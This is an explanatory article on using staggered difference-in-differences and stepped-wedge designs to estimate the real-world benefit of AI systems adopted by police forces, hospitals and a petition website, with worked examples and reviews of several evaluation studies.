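# Measuring the benefit of deployed AI systems when jurisdictions adopt them at different times

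## What a staggered comparison measures

A staggered comparison is a way of estimating what a policy or a technology achieved when different places took it up at different times. The places that have not started yet give an estimate of what would have happened in the places that have. The method belongs to a family that economists call difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. (A quasi-experiment is a study of a change that the researcher did not assign at random.)

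The method suits public bodies' use of AI well. Police forces, hospitals and school districts mostly decide for themselves whether and when to buy a system, so at any given date some have it and others do not. *Jurisdiction* here means any unit that makes this decision, such as a city, region, police force or hospital.

### Accuracy and benefit

Developers usually evaluate a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of past cases with known answers, and report how often its predictions match those answers. A deployed AI system consists of the software as an organisation uses it in ordinary work, the staff who receive its output, and the rules or habits that govern what they do next.

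A correct prediction helps only if someone acts on it and the outcome then differs from what would have happened anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where one of these steps failed. In one large pilot, researchers gave a random selection of caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a job programme for each unemployed client. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the quality of its recommendations hardly mattered. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which gives schools a risk score for each pupil, seems to have had little or no effect on how pupils fared. Information about a pupil's school and district was just as good a guide to who needed help, so the individual scores added little. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised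 the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial could establish this because it included a group of students without the scheme.

A model may also lose accuracy when a new organisation adopts it. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Staff who receive that many alerts may well stop reading them.

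The second step is to estimate the difference from what would have happened anyway. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give an invented example of doctors who read scans for cancer with and without AI. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The doctors find 160 of these cancers with the software and would have found 145 without it, so the gain is 15. This is a net gain, since the software leads them to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. If a second hospital has better doctors, who find 160 cancers with or without the software, both hospitals can report that aided doctors detect 80% of cancers, even though the software has not increased the number found at the second.

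### The counterfactual

The missing quantity in all these cases is the counterfactual, meaning the outcome in the same place and period without the system. For scans, researchers can approximate it by having doctors read the same images with and without the software. No one can rerun a city's year without the system, so its counterfactual has to come from another source, and most of the skill in evaluating a rollout goes into finding a believable one.

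Suppose a city has 100 thefts a month before it installs an AI system and 88 a month afterwards. A similar city without the system goes from 100 to 95 over the same period.

| Thefts a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting city | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Comparison city | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

The before–after comparison, which uses only the adopting city, gives 12 fewer thefts. That is the system's effect only if thefts would otherwise have stayed at 100. The difference-in-differences is the change in the adopting city minus the change in the comparison city, or −12 − (−5) = −7. It attributes 7 fewer thefts to the system, on the assumption that thefts would have fallen to 95 without it.

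The gap between 12 and 7 is a realistic concern. According to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), property crime in the United States fell by 12.4% between 2024 and 2025, and motor vehicle theft by almost 23%. A city that installed a system at the start of 2025 and saw thefts fall from 100 to 88 would have done about as well as the country as a whole. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, noted that rates were falling in cities with very different safety strategies, and said the cause of the fall in homicide was unclear. Before–after comparisons can also understate a system's benefit. Homicides rose by nearly 30% in 2020, so a city that adopted a system that January and had a 15% rise would look like a failure, though it did much better than most.

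### The two assumptions

The subtraction is trivial. Whether 7 is the effect of the system depends on two assumptions, and a little notation helps to state them exactly. Write Y(1) for a jurisdiction's outcome in a period if it has the system and Y(0) for its outcome in the same period if it does not. Write E for an average, and read the vertical bar as "among". The target is the average effect on adopters, which the technical literature calls the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT:

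ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | adopters]

After adoption, Y(1) is simply the number that adopters record. Nobody ever observes their Y(0).

The first assumption, parallel trends, supplies it. Without the system, adopters and comparison jurisdictions would have changed by the same amount. With Δ for the change from before to after:

E[ΔY(0) | adopters] = E[ΔY(0) | comparisons]

The right-hand side is observable because the comparison jurisdictions did not have the system. In the example it is −5, and adding it to the adopter's starting level of 100 gives the counterfactual of 95.

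The parallel trends assumption is about changes, so the two cities need not have the same amount of crime. A comparison city that went from 300 thefts to 295 would give the same answer. But when the levels differ, the choice of scale matters. Suppose the comparison city went from 300 to 285, a fall of 5%. The adopter's 12% fall is still 7 points larger. In counts, however, thefts fell by 15 in the comparison city and by only 12 in the adopter, so the system would appear to have added 3 thefts a month. Trends that are parallel in counts are generally not parallel in percentages, and an analyst has to say which version is plausible and why.

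Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, gives the usual model that would make the assumption true. The outcome without the system is the sum of a constant for the jurisdiction, a constant for the period that all jurisdictions share, and a temporary disturbance. The assumption then holds even if adopters have permanently higher crime and bought the system for that reason, because subtracting "before" from "after" removes the jurisdiction's constant. It can fail when jurisdictions buy in response to the temporary disturbance. Vehicle theft, for example, spiked in 2022 and 2023 after a social media challenge taught people to exploit a flaw in some Kia and Hyundai models, and by 2025 it was at its lowest in more than 20 years. The cities with the worst spikes plausibly felt the most pressure to buy something, and theft there also had the furthest to fall. Compared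 with a city that had no spike, their recovery would look like an effect of whatever they bought.

Parallel trends is best treated as an approximation. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, consider it unlikely to hold for many units over a long period, and ask instead when it is close enough to be useful. An estimate of a system's effect after five years therefore rests on a much stronger assumption than an estimate after one year.

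The second assumption is that the system has no effect before adoption, so that in every earlier period the recorded outcome equals Y(0). This would fail if, for example, the adopting city announced its new cameras and thieves stayed away the month before they were switched on. Suppose thefts that month are 100, where they would have been 110. If they would then have fallen by 5, as in the comparison city, the true counterfactual afterwards is 105, and the effect is 17 fewer thefts. The comparison still gives 7, because the "before" figure already contains part of the effect. Callaway's remedy is to move the baseline back to a period before anyone was reacting.

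### Many adoption dates

Under staggered adoption, jurisdictions start using a system at different dates and, in the standard definition, keep using it. In practice, some cancel their contracts, which complicates the analysis. A cohort is all the jurisdictions that adopted in the same period. Never-treated jurisdictions do not adopt during the study, though they may adopt later. Not-yet-treated jurisdictions adopt after the period under comparison.

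The basic quantity is now the cohort-period effect:

ATT(g,t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

Here G is a jurisdiction's adoption period, and Yₜ(g) is its outcome in period t if it adopted in period g. So ATT(2023, 2024) is the average effect in 2024 on the jurisdictions that adopted in 2023. An invented set of cities shows how one computes it, if both assumptions hold:

| Average thefts a month per city | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
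|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted at the start of 2023 | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| Adopted at the start of 2024 | 120 | 117 | 113 |
| Never adopted | 80 | 77 | 75 |

For each cohort, the baseline is the last year before it adopted. In 2023 the first cohort had 8 fewer thefts than in 2022, while the other two groups, which did not have the system yet, each had 3 fewer. So ATT(2023, 2023) is −5. By 2024 the first cohort was down 12 from its baseline. Only the never-treated cities remain as a comparison, and they were down 5, so ATT(2023, 2024) is −7, the same arithmetic as in the two-city example. The second cohort fell by 4 between 2023 and 2024 while the never-treated cities fell by 2, so ATT(2024, 2024) is −2.

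The first cohort is a misleading extra comparison for the second, even though its cities had the system in both 2023 and 2024, because the system's effect there was still growing. Thefts in the first cohort fell by 4 between those years, and 2 of those 4 came from the growing effect. Using this cohort as the comparison would put the second cohort's effect at −4 − (−4) = 0. Callaway warns against such comparisons with jurisdictions that have already adopted, which the older standard method, two-way fixed effects regression, includes in its estimate.

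People who commission evaluations usually want one number. Callaway computes an overall effect by averaging each adopter's effects over its years with the system, then averaging the results across adopters. The first cohort's average is −6 thefts a month per city and the second's is −2. If thirty cities adopted in 2023 and ten in 2024, the overall effect on adopters is −5.

A staggered comparison measures the system's effect on adopters in the years they had it. That effect may be a poor forecast for cities that did not adopt it, which perhaps had less crime of the relevant kind or fewer officers free to respond to alerts. Arkhangelsky and Imbens point out that such studies typically aim to predict what a policy would do in other places or later years, and a method that lets the effect differ for every cohort helps little with that. A mayor deciding whether to buy the system needs a further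 argument that the city resembles those that already did.

### Police analytics as a test case

Police analytics are software and sensors that detect, predict, match or summarise for police. Gunshot detection systems use networks of microphones to pick up loud bangs, classify them as gunfire or not, estimate the location and alert dispatchers. Automated plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and check them against lists of stolen or wanted cars. Most also store the sightings so detectives can search them later. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to rank places, or sometimes people, by risk, and commanders use the ranking to direct patrols. Facial recognition compares a face, for instance from a shop's camera, with a database of photographs and returns likely matches for an investigator to check. In a real-time crime centre, analysts watch camera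 feeds, plate alerts and emergency calls together and pass what they learn to officers on the way to a scene. Report-writing tools draft an officer's report, typically from body-camera audio, for the officer to correct and sign.

These tools all depend on someone's response, and they replace or supplement methods police already had. Residents phone in some gunfire, so a gunshot detector adds most where nobody calls. Patrol officers find some stolen cars without a plate reader. Companies advertise these products with large figures for crimes solved or prevented, but those figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share would have been solved or prevented anyway.

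The United States has thousands of law enforcement agencies that could serve as adopters or comparisons. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies in June 2018. Many of them also report crime counts, which can serve as the outcome. The FBI has run the Uniform Crime Reporting Program since 1930, and agencies voluntarily send it counts of the crimes that come to their attention. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) covers 17,075 agencies, which serve 96.2% of the population of all enrolled agencies.

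Police crime counts leave out crimes that nobody reported and police did not discover, so a new sensor can change the counts by changing how many crimes police discover. The agencies that participate also change from year to year. The 2024 figures came from 16,675 agencies, 400 fewer than in 2025, so an analyst who compares totals across years has to check that they cover the same agencies.

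## Choosing the outcome and the alternative

Before collecting data, an evaluator has to decide what will count as a benefit and what to compare the system with. The figures that are easiest to get are often a poor guide for either decision. For example, a gunshot detection system records its alerts from the first day, but a city may need years to learn whether shootings have fallen.

### From output to outcome

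*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a prediction and its effect. A model produces a score, the organisation turns the score into an assessment such as "high risk", a staff member decides what to do, and that decision affects the outcome. Police sensors can sometimes skip the middle steps, because a thief who notices a plate reader may stay away even if no officer reads its alerts.

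For a gunshot detector, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Link | Possible measure | A gain here establishes that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Share of alerts that were real gunfire | The system detects the right thing | Whether anyone responds |
| Action | Share of alerts that officers attend | Staff use the output | Whether attending achieves anything |
| Intermediate result | Minutes to arrival, arrests | The work has changed | Whether residents are safer |
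| Final outcome | Number of people shot | Residents are better off, if the comparison is sound | Which link produced the gain |

The outcome in the last row matters most to the public, but a study that measures nothing else is hard to act on. Raji and colleagues point out that such a study can inform only a go or no-go decision on that one system. If shootings do not fall, the city cannot tell whether officers ignored the alerts or arrived promptly and found nobody there. Better training might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

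An intermediate result can stand in for the final outcome when other evidence already connects the two. In Raji and colleagues' umbrella example, an accurate rain forecast is enough because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry. In public services, the link between the intermediate result and the final outcome is often doubtful, and labels can hide this. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 randomised trials, classes diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome. A "positive clinical result" in the review may therefore mean that doctors spotted more abnormalities, with no evidence on whether patients recovered better.

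### Petitions on Change.org

The petition website Change.org offers a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool's release dates to estimate its effects. The company launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later, in late December. As far as the researchers know, internal logistics caused the delay. That is reassuring because it suggests the timing was unrelated to how Australian petitions were faring.

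The main analysis covers 279,131 English-language petitions, 237,020 from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool and 42,111 from the eleven weeks. The researchers left out the 26 weeks of testing in between because they could not tell which users had the tool. They combined the petitions into one figure per country per week, 304 in all, and compared the change in the three early countries with the change in Australia. Trends in the four countries were similar before the release.

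The preregistered main outcome was whether a petition received a comment within 30 days, and a second outcome was whether it reached ten signatures. Both thresholds are deliberately low because a neighbourhood petition may need only tens of supporters.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 |
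| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 percentage points |
| Share with ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 percentage points |

The texts clearly changed, but the outcomes did not improve. For comments, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from −6.4 to +1.3 points, which rules out a large gain. It is less clear whether the tool did harm. The fall in signatures is statistically significant with standard errors clustered by month, but with clustering by country the interval runs from −11.6 to +1.0, which includes zero.

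The tool seems to have written well, so poor writing is an unlikely explanation for the result. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on a five-point scale, and those from after the release scored 0.70 higher for writing quality and 0.66 higher for persuasiveness. Before the release, an extra point of persuasiveness was associated with 2.4 times the odds of receiving a comment, compared with only about 1.2 times afterwards. Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations, which they did not test: petitions drafted with the tool may lack substance, readers may suspect AI, or authors who feel less ownership may do less to share their petitions. If the last is right, persuasive writing used to predict success partly because committed people wrote it, and the tool improves the writing without making authors more committed. An evaluation that relied on the older data to choose persuasiveness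 as a proxy for success would have overstated the tool's benefit.

The study also followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions. Among those who gained access to the tool between the two, the share whose petition drew a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But the share also fell among people who never had the tool, and the difference between the two declines is well within what chance could produce.

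### Stroke imaging in Gothenburg

A study may also find no effect on the final outcome because it was too small to detect one. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) followed 970 patients in western Sweden who had a thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter up from the groin and pulls a clot out of a brain artery. Patients lose more brain tissue the longer this is delayed. In June 2022, all seven stroke hospitals in the region began using Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that checks scans for bleeding and clots and maps blood flow in the brain.

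After adjustment for differences between patients, the median time from scan to groin puncture fell from 47 minutes in the year before the hospitals adopted the software to 36 and then 35 minutes in the next two years. Most of the reduction came at the six smaller hospitals, which transfer patients to Gothenburg for the procedure. The blood-flow maps arrived only about one minute sooner, so the rest of the gain must come from later steps, such as quicker decisions about transfer, or from something other than the software. Karlsson and colleagues report no other major change to the workflow, but every hospital started at once, so this is a before–after comparison without a control group. They cite a randomised trial of a rival product by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues that found a saving of 11 minutes, so an effect of this size is plausible.

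Patients' recovery did not differ significantly between periods. Over the three years, 73% improved early and 46% had a good result at 90 days. The researchers calculated that the study could have detected only a much larger benefit than such a time saving would produce, so its null result is weak evidence against a benefit. The evidence for a benefit is the separate finding that faster treatment helps. That finding may apply less here, because doctors chose these patients with scans that favour people whose strokes progress slowly.

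### Outcomes that the system alters

Some measures change because the system changes what people record. In Gothenburg, timing for the blood-flow maps originally ended when they reached the hospital's image archive. After June 2022, it ended when the report appeared in the new app. This difference could matter when the estimated gain is one minute.

The group of treated patients may have changed too. The hospital performed 298 thrombectomies in the year before it adopted the software and 378 in the second year after, possibly because the software found patients whom doctors would have missed. If those extra patients were sicker than average, the software could have helped every one of them and still lowered the average recovery among treated patients. Counting good recoveries among all stroke patients in the region, treated or not, would avoid this problem.

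Police sensors raise the same problem in a stronger form. Suppose a district has 100 incidents of gunfire a month and residents phone in 20 of them. A detector then picks up 70, including those 20. Recorded gunfire more than triples even though actual gunfire hasn't changed. If arrests rise from 4 a month to 7, the share of recorded incidents that end in arrest drops from 20% to 10%, and a useful system looks like a failure. An evaluator needs an outcome that is recorded independently of the sensor, such as the number of gunshot victims treated in hospitals.

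Decisions can also make outcomes impossible to observe. Raji and colleagues note that when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the hearing. A court that detained more people after buying a risk tool would record fewer missed hearings, even if the tool's scores were worthless.

### The clearance rate

Police departments and their suppliers often cite the clearance rate, which is crimes closed by arrest or its equivalent, divided by crimes reported. As a ratio, it can rise because the top number grows or because the bottom one shrinks. Suppose a city has 1,000 thefts and clears 100 of them, a rate of 10%. The next year it has 890 thefts and again clears 100. The rate is now 100 ÷ 890, or 11.2%, without a single extra arrest. (A fall of that size is realistic: Mourtgos and Adams, describing their 2026 study of plate readers in City Journal, put the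 associated drop in vehicle theft at about 11%.)

If the system deterred those 110 thefts, the benefit already appears in the theft count, and adding the higher clearance rate counts it twice. If thefts fell for some other reason, the system may have achieved nothing. Each remaining theft is now likelier to end in an arrest, but the same detectives with fewer cases might manage that without new technology. The clearance rate can also stay the same when the system works. If the city had cleared 89 of the remaining 890 thefts, the rate would still have been 10%, even if the system had prevented 110 thefts.

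According to Hult's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*, reported vehicle thefts in South Dakota fell by 27% in 2025 while arrests barely changed, and the clearance rate rose from 12% to 16%. Dividing 12% by 0.73 gives 16.4%, so the fall in reports accounts for the whole improvement. Supporters of plate readers nevertheless saw the state's theft figures as a sign that the technology makes suspects easier to find. Vehicle theft fell by almost 23% nationally that year, and Sioux Falls, the state's largest city, did not install its 25 readers until the summer. A police spokesman there said the department had not done the statistical work to link the readers to the fall in thefts. The larceny figures are better evidence of improved policing, since arrests rose by 246 while reports fell by 1,277, but they still do not identify the cause.

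The simple remedy is to estimate effects on thefts and clearances separately, each per 100,000 residents, and to treat the ratio of clearances to thefts as a descriptive statistic.

### The alternative

A benefit is always a benefit over something. Take the invented city that had 88 thefts a month with its AI system and would have had 95 without it, and add two further options it might have chosen:

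| What the city could have done instead | Thefts a month | The system's benefit, at 88 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 95 | 7 fewer thefts |
| Bought an older, simpler tool | 90 | 2 fewer thefts |
| Spent the same money on crime analysts | 86 | 2 more thefts |

All three answers are correct. The city can use the first to judge whether the system works at all, the second to judge whether it is worth upgrading, and the third to judge whether it was the right purchase. The Sioux Falls council, which approved $168,000 for its plate-reader contract, presumably wanted the third.

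A staggered comparison measures the benefit of a system relative to whatever the comparison jurisdictions were doing. If half of them already had another company's plate readers, the estimate falls somewhere between the first row and the second. The effect in the third row can't be estimated unless some jurisdictions received similar money and hired people with it. If an adopting department pays for software by leaving posts vacant, the software's estimated effect also includes the effect of losing those officers.

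The alternative in the Swedish study was a radiologist making the blood-flow maps by hand, which could take less than a minute, so AI could save little time on that step. Hassan and colleagues, cited by Karlsson and colleagues, reported saving 86 minutes at a hospital where patients had previously waited 207 minutes from arrival to puncture. At the main Gothenburg hospital, where patients go directly to the scanner, those who came straight there had waited about 36 minutes from scan to puncture. A buyer whose service is already fast should expect to save much less than 86 minutes.

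Summaries of many studies tend to combine results from trials that compared AI with different alternatives. Of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 12 compared AI with no intervention or a waiting list, 30 with standard care, and 12 with a human-delivered equivalent such as telephone therapy. They report positive results in 40 of the 54, but it is much easier to outperform a waiting list than care delivered by a person.

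The alternative need not involve technology. Raji and colleagues cite research in which expanding access to a service improved people's welfare more than predicting more accurately who needed it did.

### Access and use

Jurisdictions buy access to a system, and their staff then use it a lot, a little or not at all. Corpus and colleagues estimated the effect of access to the Change.org tool. Their classifier for detecting drafts from the tool flagged 67.9% of petitions in the countries that had it and 27.7% in Australia in the last week of the comparison. Some of the Australian figure is error, since the classifier flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The rest probably reflects people who used a general chatbot. The study therefore compares a built-in tool with a world where other AI tools are readily available, and does not measure how AI-written petitions would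 do relative to petitions in a world without AI.

Dividing the effect of access to a tool by the share of people who use it gives the effect of use, but only if the tool makes no difference to non-users. If a report-writing tool saves 12 minutes a shift averaged over all officers, and 40% of them use it, the saving per user is 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30 minutes. The assumption is doubtful on Change.org, where readers who suspect that some petitions were written with AI may trust all petitions less, including those written without it.

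Comparing users with non-users directly is usually worse, because staff choose when to use a tool. Nagaratnam and colleagues found that stroke patients in England spent 128 minutes at the first hospital when staff used Brainomix, against 192 when they did not. They acknowledged that staff may have run the software on more straightforward cases, which could explain some of the gap. A public body deciding whether to sign a contract normally needs to know the effect of access, because low use would reduce the benefit it gets. The effect of use is more helpful to a body that already has the system and is considering training more staff.

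### Whose average

Adopters rarely benefit equally, so the overall effect depends on how the analyst weights them. In the earlier example of staggered adoption, weighting each city equally gave 5 fewer thefts a month. Weighting the two cohorts equally gives 4, because the ten late adopters, which benefited less, then count as much as the thirty early ones. *Stacked Triple Differences* (2026) recommends weighting cohorts by size, which yields the average effect on a randomly chosen adopter, and reporting the equal-cohort figure only alongside it. It also warns against weights that favour the most precisely measured cohorts, because two samples from the same population will then generally estimate different averages.

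Counting residents equally is a further choice, and it can change the answer much more. Suppose a system cuts theft by 10% in each of nine towns of 20,000 people and has no effect in a city of 820,000. The average reduction is 9% if each jurisdiction counts equally, but 1.8% if each resident does. Both figures are correct, but a small-town mayor would care about the first, while a state government deciding whether to subsidise the system for everyone would care about the second.

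Crime is even more concentrated than this in some places. Hult reports that about 70% of recorded crime in South Dakota comes from two metropolitan areas, so an average that counted each of the state's police agencies equally would mostly describe places with little crime to prevent. The Change.org study also weights its countries equally, so Canada, with 25,250 petitions, counts as much as the United States, with 256,491. The equal weighting makes little difference there, because comparing each country separately with Australia gave similar results.

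## Planning the rollout and recording who adopted when

Once an evaluator has chosen an outcome and an alternative, the estimate depends mostly on which jurisdictions get the system when. A state buying for forty cities can often still choose the order. Someone evaluating the purchase three years later has to find out what order occurred and work with it.

### Drawing lots for the order

Few public bodies can install a system everywhere on the same day, so some places have to wait. In a stepped-wedge trial, the organiser decides by lot who waits. Suppose a state has bought an anti-theft system for 40 cities:

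1. It confirms that none of the 40 already uses such a system, and collects theft counts from all of them for a period before anyone starts.
2. It draws lots to divide the cities into four groups of ten.
3. It switches on one group every three months and changes nothing in the others.
4. It keeps collecting counts from all 40 until the last group has had the system for a while.

| Group | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
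|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | on | on | on | on |
| B | off | off | on | on | on |
| C | off | off | off | on | on |
| D | off | off | off | off | on |

In an ordinary rollout, cities with a recent spike in theft may press to go first, and their thefts would probably have fallen even without the system. If the order is drawn by lot, a city with a spike is as likely to land in group D as in group A. So between July and September, groups A and B differ from groups C and D only by chance and by having the system. The random draw makes parallel trends hold on average over all the orders it could have produced.

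*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* separates "vertical" comparisons, between groups in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between a group's earlier and later periods. Only the vertical comparisons preserve the randomisation, while the horizontal ones depend on how the analyst models the background trend. This is why Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider the stepped wedge design more prone to bias than a trial that gives the system to half the sites at once and withholds it from the rest. The risk is greatest when the sites are few and dissimilar.

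The design allows little time for vertical comparisons. The first and last columns of the table offer none, and group A has used the system for only nine months when the last comparison group adopts it. To measure the effect after two years of use, a state has to keep some cities waiting until two years after the first ones adopt.

*Five questions* argues that if the main reason for the rollout is to measure an effect, organisers may delay some sites only when they are unsure whether the system works. If they are rolling the system out for its expected benefits and cannot avoid phases, randomising the order adds no delay and gives better evidence than most non-randomised studies. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, for example, the University of Wisconsin's health system had bought licences for software that drafts clinical notes regardless of any trial. It could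 not start all its clinicians at once, so it randomised the order. Organisers can also randomise whole cities, as in a Brazilian trial of software for reading chest X-rays described in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*.

The stepped wedge design has practical drawbacks. Dreischulte, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Pro's and con's of the stepped wedge design in cluster randomised trials*, report longer trials and trouble fitting training visits to a random schedule. Ideally, sites would not know their start date, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes, but they usually want time to prepare. With early notice, they may change their behaviour before the start, which would distort the baseline. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a trial of a hospital programme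 against delirium in which low enrolment, poor data and large differences between sites left the researchers unable to draw any valid conclusion.

An administrator can turn software off again, which is not possible with most interventions. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of fracture-detection software in which three groups of hospital sites switch the tool on and off in alternate months, with a random starting position. Every site then supplies several comparisons in six months. This design suits a tool whose effect ends when it is off. It would work badly for street cameras, because thieves who have learned to avoid an area may stay away for a while after the cameras are switched off.

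### Two studies of one stroke alert

Viz.ai sells software that examines scans for a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts the stroke team's phones. Two studies measured its effect on the time from a patient's arrival to the groin puncture that begins a thrombectomy, and their estimates differ by a factor of three. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a stepped-wedge trial in Houston. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a before–after study of one Florida hospital.

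| | Houston trial | Florida study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4 | 1 |
| Period | January 2021 to February 2022 | July 2018 to July 2022 |
| Thrombectomy patients | 243 | 222 |
| Start dates | Planned in advance, in random order for three hospitals | July 2020 |
| Median minutes, before and after | 100 and 88 | 109 and 75 |
| Estimated saving | 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2) | 34 minutes, with no comparison hospital |

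The Houston hospitals all sent scans to the software from the start of the trial, but the supplier withheld alerts from each hospital until its planned date. This let technicians fix transmission problems before doctors received alerts. Every hospital started on time. The researchers counted the app's active users each week and found almost none before each hospital's start date and a sharp, lasting rise afterwards, so the planned dates match actual use.

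Several things could explain the gap between 11 and 34 minutes. Hospitals work constantly on this measure because their accreditation depends on it, and four years allow much more time for other improvements than fourteen months. Akhter and colleagues respond that times showed no trend before or after July 2020 and dropped abruptly when the software arrived, and that they know of no other major change that would have affected the times. This makes gradual drift unlikely, but it does not rule out another change that arrived with the software, such as fresh attention to stroke from managers.

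In Houston, nearly all of the gain (9.8 minutes) came after the scan began, which is where scan-reading software should help. In Florida, only about 18 of the 34 minutes saved came after staff had read the scan. Akhter and colleagues suggest that the app's early "possible stroke" message sped up the preceding steps. That is possible, but any general tightening of the hospital's routine would also have sped them up. The patients may differ too, since the share of stroke patients who received a thrombectomy rose from 11.2% to 18.1%.

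Part of the Florida hospital's larger figure may be real, since the hospital started slightly slower and its staff had two years to get used to the app, compared with less than one in Houston. Still, a buyer should plan on saving about 11 minutes. Most of the earlier studies that Akhter and colleagues cite found savings of 12 to 22.5 minutes, hospitals that see a dramatic improvement are more likely to write it up, and one of the Florida authors works for Viz.ai.

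The Houston trial also has weaknesses, mainly because it had so few hospitals. The main model did not adjust for the date. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues added the month of the trial, the estimate stayed at 11.3 minutes but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. The academic hospital was deliberately placed last because its many trainees needed more preparation, so only three hospitals drew lots. Three hospitals have only six possible orders, so a test based purely on the draw could never give a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the software did nothing) below one in six. The reported significance therefore rests on the regression's assumptions as well as on the lottery. Those assumptions matter a great deal with few sites, and in the simulations in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, no common method both avoided bias and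 kept false positives at 5%.

The trial found no detectable difference in patients' independence after 90 days, but it was too small to rule one out. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. The researchers have no clear explanation for this, and saving 11 minutes is unlikely to account for it.

### Rollouts without a lottery

England's health service paid for hospitals to use HeartFlow's software, which estimates from a heart scan whether a narrowed artery is restricting blood flow. The aim was to spare patients an invasive angiogram, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,688 patients scanned at 27 hospitals before the hospitals had the software with 54,865 scanned afterwards. Within two years, 16.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had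 an angiogram. Angiograms that led to no treatment fell from 8.7% to 7.3%, and other heart tests from 189 to 167 per 1,000 patients.

The order of adoption was not randomised. Each hospital began when its computer systems and data agreements were ready, which took some up to three years. The main analysis adjusts for patients' age and illnesses but not for the date of the scan. Angiograms were already becoming less common nationally, so the software probably did not cause all of the fall. After adjustment, heart attacks were 18% more frequent in the group with access, which is also hard to interpret without accounting for the date. Fairbairn and colleagues note that this group spent more of its follow-up in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the difference was not significant when they matched similar patients. Because hospitals started at different times, an analyst could instead compare patients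 scanned in the same month at hospitals with and without the software, so that both groups' follow-up covered the same part of the pandemic.

The study also excluded hospitals that ran 50 or fewer analyses in their first year. This rule removes early problems with the software, but also hospitals that had it and barely used it. The results therefore describe enthusiastic adopters, in a programme that only 54 of 124 hospital trusts had joined after three years even though the software was free.

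When start dates bunch together, there is little time to compare hospitals that have a system with hospitals that don't. The Korean study *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 164,761 admissions at three hospitals that introduced DeepCARS, VUNO's program for predicting cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. Cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent afterwards (95% interval 4% to 35%). But hospitals with and without the software coexisted only from 2023 to February 2024, so the last sixteen months of data, which run to June 2025, have no comparison hospital.

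The main model therefore leaves out the calendar year. That is a serious gap, because a national disruption to healthcare in 2024 overlapped almost entirely with the period when one hospital was using the software, and that hospital supplied 44% of the later admissions. When the researchers matched patients within the same hospital and year, the estimated reduction was 27%, but the interval ran from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase. They did not record how staff responded to alerts, so they cannot show that the software changed care. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO.

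*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS in four other Korean hospitals. An independent statistician randomised the order in which the hospitals adopted the system, and each hospital learned its start date one month ahead. The trial finished recruiting in March 2026, and results are expected in 2027.

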